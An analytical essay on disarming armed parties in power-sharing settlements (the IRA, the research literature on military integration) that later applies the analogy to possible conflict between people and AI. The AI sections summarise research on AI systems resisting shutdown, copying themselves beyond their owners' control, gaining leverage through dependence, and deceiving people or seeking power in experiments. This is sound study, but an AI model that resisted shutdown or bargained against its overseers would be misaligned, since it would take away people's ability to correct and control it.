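Under the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, Northern Ireland's parties share ministries in proportion to their seats, and important votes need support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, won 18 of the 108 seats that June, which entitled it to two of the ten departments. The IRA, which had fought British rule since 1969, was on ceasefire but had not given up any weapons.

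The Good Friday Agreement did not require the IRA to disarm before Sinn Féin took office. The parties only promised to use whatever influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years. The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, would verify it. The IRA would not surrender weapons to the British, but it could destroy them itself or let the commission do so. British law barred prosecutors from using the weapons as evidence.

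The order of events was uneven, and each side complained that the other had been paid first:

| Date | What the IRA did | What happened in politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | Kept its ceasefire | Britain and Ireland released its prisoners, and Sinn Féin entered government in December 1999 |
| February–June 2000 | Let two outsiders inspect some arms dumps | Britain suspended the new government in February and restored it in May, after the IRA had promised inspections |
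| October 2001 | Destroyed a first batch of weapons | The unionist first minister, who had resigned over the delay, returned to office, and Britain began removing army watchtowers |
| April 2002 and October 2003 | Destroyed two more batches | Britain suspended the government again in October 2002 after allegations of IRA spying |
| July–September 2005 | Ended its armed campaign and destroyed the rest | Britain announced large troop cuts, and a new joint government took office in May 2007 |

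The two inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, now South Africa's president. They returned to the dumps to check that nobody had touched the weapons. During the final destruction of the weapons, the commission compared what it saw with estimates from the British and Irish security services. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister also watched, so that each community had a witness it could believe. The IRA refused to allow photographs, which it considered humiliating, and the commission never published its inventory. Many unionists were unconvinced, and their largest party did not share power with Sinn Féin until 20 months later.

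Sinn Féin lost little political power by disarming, because its formal share of power depended on its votes. It won 18 seats in the Northern Ireland Assembly in 1998, 24 in 2003 and 28 in 2007. The IRA's weapons had helped bring the party into talks, but unionists later refused to share government with it while the IRA was armed. Lebanon's fixed quotas make it harder for Hezbollah to exchange its weapons for political power.

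The IRA had also been much weaker than the British state for decades. It could go on killing, but it had no prospect of winning Northern Ireland by force. Hezbollah before 2024 and the RSF in 2023 would have given up far more coercive power by disarming, so they might not have been willing to follow the same procedure.

### What verification can do

In Northern Ireland and Nepal, the two successful cases, outsiders checked the weapons, and the weaker army never had to hand them to its enemy. Both sides made concessions in stages, so IRA or Maoist leaders could stop before the final stage if they saw the other side cheat. Yemen's government depended on a promise of withdrawal that no one could enforce. Iraq's current plan sends the factions' weapons to the PMF's own commission, without an independent check.

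Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, examined 292 peace agreements from 1975 to 2021 and found that only 78 covered all three usual steps of disarmament: collecting weapons, disbanding units and helping fighters return to civilian life. Third parties had a role in 62 per cent of those 78. These figures cover only what the parties signed, so they cannot show whether outside involvement made disarmament more likely.

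### What the statistical studies found

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied whether sharing power makes peace last. They examined 38 civil wars that ended by negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and counted how many of four kinds of power each settlement shared or divided: political, territorial, military and economic. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of them.

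A later test with more recent agreements did not confirm this. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, assembled 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 and repeated the analysis from Hartzell and Hoddie's 2007 book, following each agreement for five years. They counted six kinds of power-sharing, excluding territorial power-sharing. Each additional kind was associated with a 17 per cent lower risk of renewed violence (hazard ratio 0.83, standard error 0.15), but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Guaranteed places in the military were associated with a higher risk, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Places on commissions and similar bodies were the only kind clearly associated with longer peace.

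Parties that sign a military pact do not always carry it out. Hoddie and Hartzell's *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003) examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power, and found better prospects for peace where the parties had carried out those terms completely. Jarstad and Nilsson's *From Words to Deeds* (2008) extended the idea to 83 agreements from 1989 to 2004. It recorded whether the parties had fully implemented political, military and territorial pacts within five years, and how long the signatories stayed at peace. Peace tended to last longer where military and territorial pacts had been implemented, while implementing political pacts made no significant difference. Jarstad and Nilsson argue that merging armies or giving up territory requires sacrifice, so a side that does it shows that it means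 to keep the peace.

Their estimated hazard ratio for an implemented military pact was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, or practically zero, which looks almost too good. A model usually produces such a number when no case in the group failed, and the size of the true effect cannot be estimated from it. They also did not count a deal that merely let each side keep its own forces as a military pact, so their result is evidence for merging armies but little evidence about keeping them separate.

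Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, compared how well peace held with and without agreements to bring rebels into a national army. They found that the agreements had no significant effect in the short or long term. They attributed this partly to agreements being badly designed and not fully carried out, and thought integration worked more by giving fighters an income than by making anyone safer.

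Johnson's *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* offers a way to reconcile some of these results by separating posts for rebel leaders in the high command or defence ministry from the integration of ordinary soldiers. Her data cover 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. She counted a settlement as successful if fighting between the pair stopped within six months and did not resume for five years, which happened in 72 pairs. Posts for leaders multiplied the odds of success by roughly 13 in her simpler model. Integrating soldiers had no significant effect. She argues that a share in command eases the commitment problem, while giving up troops alone makes it worse.

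Johnson also distinguished temporary coalitions, which expire after the next election, from guarantees written into the constitution. For an otherwise average conflict, her model predicts success 58 per cent of the time with no power-sharing, 22 per cent with a temporary coalition and 94 per cent with a constitutional guarantee. Incumbents usually win the first election after a war, so a rebel party that expects to lose has reason to go back to fighting before it disarms. Cambodia, Yemen, Sudan, South Sudan and Nepal all had temporary arrangements, though Nepal's Maoists won the election. Northern Ireland's arrangement was permanent. Sudan fits the argument about military posts less well, because Dagalo was the second most powerful man in the state when he went to war.

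Militias that fought for the government may need separate treatment. In *Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal*, Koren and Mukherjee (2022) collected data on 160 pro-government groups after 144 civil conflicts. Where governments had put such groups into the security forces, their model predicted that 94 per cent of cases would see renewed conflict by the twelfth year, compared with 45 per cent of other cases. They attribute this to fighters getting official weapons and legal cover while staying loyal to their old commanders. Bringing the groups into politics instead seemed to reduce the risk, but that effect was not statistically significant. The result is worrying for Iraq, though some of their models gave effects that they considered unrealistically large.

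Successful integration can also bring risks. De Bruin (2024) argues that power-sharing can raise the danger of a coup, either because established officers fear losing rank, as she found in Burundi, or because former rebels gain the access they need to carry one out, as she found in Guinea-Bissau.

### The argument that politics explains both

In *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War* (2016), Krebs and Licklider argue against crediting merged armies with peace. They compared 11 countries over four decades, including Lebanon. Peace had lasted longer where integration went deeper, but they were not persuaded that integration had caused peace, or that failure to integrate had caused war, in any of the 11. Leaders who trusted each other enough to merge their armies would probably have kept the peace anyway. Experts usually attribute peace in Burundi and Mozambique to stalemate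 and exhaustion. Lebanon's army integrated impressively, but the country's sectarian politics prevented anyone from using it to keep order.

They also argue that foreign governments should stop pressing integration on reluctant parties, because a strong army in a weak state may threaten civilian rule. That recommendation goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since integration that rarely causes peace by itself may still be useful as part of a settlement. In a study of 77 post-conflict societies, Bussmann found that war was more likely to return where rebel forces stayed separate during integration, and also where the military played a large part in the economy. Both conditions describe the PMF fairly well.

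### Why the comparison can mislead

Neither side of this debate can run an experiment. Leaders choose whether to sign a pact and whether to carry it out, and the reasons for their choices may also affect whether peace lasts. Suppose that half of 100 settlements are between leaders who trust each other and half are between leaders who don't. Peace lasts in 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, whether or not the armies merge. If armies merge in 90 per cent of the first group but only 10 per cent of the second, peace will last in 75 per cent of the settlements with merged armies and 35 per cent of the others. A researcher who could not measure trust might wrongly attribute this 40-point difference to the mergers.

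The bias can also make power-sharing look worse than it is, because leaders may use it only in the hardest cases. A government may share power only with enemies it cannot beat, or put a militia on the payroll only when the militia is too dangerous to dismiss. Koren and Mukherjee's result could partly reflect this.

Researchers have made some attempts to deal with the problem. Johnson tested whether conditions before a settlement, such as the rebels' relative strength, predicted its terms, and found no clear pattern. This helps, but no dataset includes trust between two leaders. Jarstad and Nilsson considered a statistical correction but rejected it because it could not handle pacts whose implementation changed from year to year. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that the way a war ended influenced whether a country adopted power-sharing,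 and that power-sharing did not prevent new conflict. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, however, concludes that sharing executive power in multiethnic states works much better than its reputation suggests.

*Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration* (Sharif 2026) introduces yearly data on 83 disarmament programmes from 1980 to 2020, including how far each side carried out its other promises. Researchers could use these data to check whether disarmament or concessions came first, which they cannot learn from a dataset of signed agreements.

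Research on this subject also leaves out some relevant cases. Johnson excluded Northern Ireland because its parties were only loosely tied to armed groups, and Fontana and colleagues point out that a widely used collection of peace agreements omits Lebanon's Taif Agreement. Most of the data cover governments and rebels in the first years after a war, so they provide little evidence about a party that has kept both its ministries and its army for 20 years.

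Cambodia, Sudan and the others are also well known because of how they ended. Journalists and scholars pay less attention when an armed partner does nothing dramatic. Bosnia kept separate armies for a decade after its war ended in 1995, with thousands of NATO-led troops present, and then merged them without returning to war. Iraq's two main Kurdish parties fought each other in the 1990s and have since governed their region together for most of two decades, each with its own Peshmerga. Four failures in six famous cases therefore do not mean that two thirds of such arrangements fail. Estimating the real rate would require listing every government with an armed partner and counting the uneventful years as well as the wars.

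## How far the comparison carries over to AI

No government has yet had to share power with an AI system, so there are no cases to study. Two papers draw on the theory that explains why fixed shares of power came under strain in Lebanon and Iraq. Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict in which AI is one side. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask which legal rights would make a war between people and AI less likely. Neither paper discusses Hezbollah or the PMF, so the comparison with armed parties goes beyond what the papers argue.

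### Fearon's model with AI on one side

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers future AI systems that have roughly human abilities, have goals that conflict with people's, and can plan around what others will do. He leaves out much weaker systems, which people could control, and much stronger ones, which would have almost no reason to bargain. The AI side could be one system, many identical copies acting together, or scattered systems fighting a guerrilla war inside an existing state, and it would not need a government.

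He first considers disagreement about who would win a war, a problem that a hidden arsenal creates between an armed party and its partners. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, bargaining fails whenever optimism puts their estimates of who would win more than 25 percentage points apart. Powell's condition for a sudden shift in strength gives the same figure.

Goldstein thinks such a gap is likely, partly because AI capability is hard to measure. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and developers have little insight into how their systems reach decisions. There would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and weapons that kill people may have no effect on software. He concedes that both sides might be equally unsure and still agree, but they might also analyse the same evidence differently, each would have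 reason to bluff, and many people would assume that an AI could never resist them.

The balance of strength would also keep shifting. More data and computing power improve AI models fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI may also help design better AI, so each improvement speeds up the next. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, which would give people a strong motive for preventive war.

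Some bargains would shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker afterwards and would have to trust whoever held the switch, much as Hezbollah would have to trust its rivals after giving up its missiles. A right for AI systems to improve themselves would create the opposite problem, since even a limited right would give them some more power.

If fighting started, Goldstein sees few natural places for it to stop. Armies have sometimes spared cities or halted at a coastline because each side expected the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or coastline, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

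He proposes remedies for each problem. Better tests, war games and research into how models work internally would reduce disagreement about strength. Governments could limit the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. They could also give AI a territory of its own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. Another option is to include AI systems in democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight each other.

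Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems on varied designs so that they would find it hard to act together, but a state of their own would make that easier. Political inclusion has a mixed record. Hezbollah and the Iraqi factions held ministries for years without giving up their weapons.

### Rights that both sides gain from

Under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it. An AI with goals of its own would therefore expect to lose everything once people noticed, and further penalties could not deter it. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a game with illustrative payoffs:

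| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side earns more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

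A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only for some payoffs. With these numbers, people could guarantee an obedient AI 1,500 and keep 3,500, and both would prefer that to fighting. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no guarantee would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The guarantee is also hard to believe, because people give something up for as long as they honour it, and they would have more reason to break it if they expected the AI to become more powerful than they are.

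Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce any number of small exchanges like this, but they could not enforce a treaty against all-out war, because there might be no court left after a breach. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than a successful attack.

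This calculation ignores discounting, the lower value that a player puts on later gains. Salib and Goldstein reply that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. For trade to be the better choice, the discount must stay below 0.06 per cent per exchange. That is equivalent to about 20 per cent a year if the two sides trade daily, but less than 1 per cent if they trade monthly. The case for contract rights is therefore much stronger if trade is frequent or its value keeps growing.

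Even with frequent trade, each side would attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AI is weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. They would withhold rights to privacy, copying and self-improvement, which could make AI systems stronger or harder to measure. They would also add duties, such as disclosing how an AI uses its computing power. They argue that an AI with property could be made to respect these duties because it would have something to lose.

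Iraq's experience both supports and limits this argument. The factions of the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) never overthrew the government that paid them, but prime ministers who needed their support could seldom take the benefits away. Ministers would find it just as hard to fine an AI if they relied on its work.

### Which parts match

| In Lebanon or Iraq | With AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
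| Formal share of seats, ministries and vetoes | Legal rights or vetoes for AI systems | Hypothetical so far, since AI systems are property |
| Coercive power | What AI systems could take or block if they stopped following instructions | Partial, because capability matters only with access to money, networks or machines |
| A state payroll that does not bring command | Public electricity, land and contracts that do not bring control of the AI | Fairly good, though a power supply is easier to cut off than some 200,000 salaries |
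| An arsenal that protects its owner's share | The ability to resist shutdown or to self-improve | Good, because giving it up weakens the side that does so |
| Voters and a home community | None that belongs to the AI itself | Poor |
| A foreign patron | A company or state that runs copies abroad | Possible |

An AI might also acquire a veto that no law had given it. At Doha, Hezbollah's alliance got enough ministers to bring down the cabinet by resigning. If a country's hospitals and tax offices all ran on one AI model, the model's withdrawal could stop the government's work in a similar way, and ministers might make concessions to prevent that.

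### What a yearly review would miss

The seat shares in Lebanon's parliament have lasted more than 35 years, and AI could outpace even a settlement that the parties reviewed every year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time in its original data for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

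| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | About 100 times | 11 times |

The growth rate in time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would still leave growth of between eight and 13 times a year. The horizons are less certain, partly because by January METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

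Task length does not measure coercive power. A model that can finish a software job ten times as long is not ten times as likely to win a conflict, and it may be no more able to control a street or a ministry. Counts of Hezbollah's rockets were a similarly poor guide to its power inside Lebanon. Task length also leaves out much of what a strategist would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say how large an improvement is. A tenfold increase in task length therefore cannot be used in Powell's condition as a change in the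 chance of winning.

The current rate of AI progress suggests that calendar dates are a poor basis for a settlement with AI. Iraq moved its disarmament deadline by nine months. In that time, at this rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold. Negotiators could instead agree to reopen the terms whenever tests showed that capabilities had changed by a set amount, but both sides would have to trust the tests.

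The pace may also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one of the leading developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, which is an early form of the feedback that Goldstein feared.

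### Copies, owners and constituents

Hezbollah took decades to build its army. The owner of an AI system can copy it as fast as hardware allows, so its strength could increase suddenly, which rarely happens with a militia. But a government could copy its own AI systems just as fast, and the balance of power might depend less on the number of copies than on who controls the hardware.

Developers can retrain an AI to change its goals, whereas no Lebanese government could rewrite Hezbollah's aims. But retraining also makes an AI's promises less reliable, because an AI that agreed to a deal in January might have different goals by March, or have been replaced by a successor.

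Most AI systems run on hardware that belongs to someone else. Salib and Goldstein accept that people can still switch off today's systems, which they consider too weak for strategic conflict. Hezbollah, by contrast, had its own depots, which Lebanese ministers could not lock remotely. People would be less able to switch off an AI if it copied itself to computers its owner did not control, or if so many people relied on it that switching it off would cause too much disruption.

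AI systems might not act as a single party. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with identical goals could act as one player if they could coordinate, but they leave open how to count AI systems. If copies diverged, the PMF would be a better comparison than Hezbollah, because an agreement with one PMF leader or one AI model might not bind the others.

An AI also may not want power. Hezbollah was created to fight, whereas companies build most AI systems to do what customers ask. Salib and Goldstein argue that more resources help with almost any goal, and they cite experiments in which models deceived people, resisted changes to their goals or sought power in text-based games. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it will be in systems trained to avoid it. Salib has argued elsewhere that an AI with goals would have reasons not to improve itself rapidly,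 presumably because the improved version might not share those goals.

Armed parties have supporters and sponsors as well as fighters, so efforts to disarm Hezbollah also had to deal with the fears of Lebanese Shia and the plans of Iran. An AI has no home community to defend, but it could still acquire human allies, such as firms that profit from it or a foreign government that wants to weaken a rival.

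### An AI partner, or a company that controls one

So far the armed party has been the AI itself. The comparison is closer if the armed party is a company, ministry or political faction that uses an obedient AI as its force. Such a group would have leaders who could negotiate, and perhaps voters, ministers and foreign backers. Contract rights for AI would do little here, because an obedient AI has no goals of its own to trade for. Better control over AI would not help either, since it would make the AI more useful to whoever gave the orders. Salib and Goldstein note that two hostile groups could each have an AI that served them faithfully and still be in conflict.

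Fear of a split in the ranks held back Lebanon's army in May 2008. AI could also remove this kind of restraint on the use of force, because a faction that relied mainly on AI systems to fight would have fewer people whose refusal could stop it.

A company that controls an advanced AI is still not an armed party. It holds no ministries and commands no fighters, and the state can tax it, search its offices and arrest its executives. But it controls much of the evidence about its strength. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on hidden evidence. The commission that verified the IRA's disarmament also kept its inventory secret, but the IRA's arsenal was not growing during the count, while an AI company's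 capabilities may grow during a review.

### Whether war is the right model

The conclusion that people and AI will fight by default depends heavily on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein chose a game in which attacking is always each side's best move, partly because that kind is the hardest to escape, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. If people and AI already depended on each other for power, repairs and income, an attack could destroy much of what the winner hoped to take. Each side might then prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. War would still be possible, but it would come from mistrust rather than a standing incentive to attack.

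Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer doubts that a superior AI would have any reason to trade with people. Even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain by leaving them the less valuable ones, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. They concede that this fails if the AI is short of something people need to survive, such as energy. This exception is large because data centres and people already draw on the same power grids.

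Treating humanity as one player is also unrealistic. Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than the make-up of the AI side, but divisions on the human side could change the game. Hezbollah needed allies for its veto, and an AI or the company behind it could similarly gain a great deal from rivalry among governments, even if it was much weaker than all of them together.

### Slowing the shift itself

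If rapid shifts in strength are the main danger, governments could try to slow them instead of designing a settlement that survives them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

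The wait targets the feedback between AI and AI research, and would give evaluators time to test a model before it contributed to a successor. But it is short compared with a political negotiation, and at the current rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in 60 to 90 days. Powell's results on gradual shifts give the idea some support, but a delay between models does not limit how much stronger each one is. Goldstein's proposal to cap capabilities would do that, but it would sacrifice far more of AI's benefits.

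Enforcement should be easier than in Baghdad, where armed men could surround the prime minister's office, because AI companies have no armed forces. The harder problem is a foreign developer that does not wait. Governments would need a way to check on each other, or each would suspect that its own delay was giving a rival the advantage. Amodei heads a company the rules would cover, so competitors have reason to ask whether the thresholds would favour it. The proposed evaluators would be more convincing if companies could not redact their most important evidence before governments saw it.
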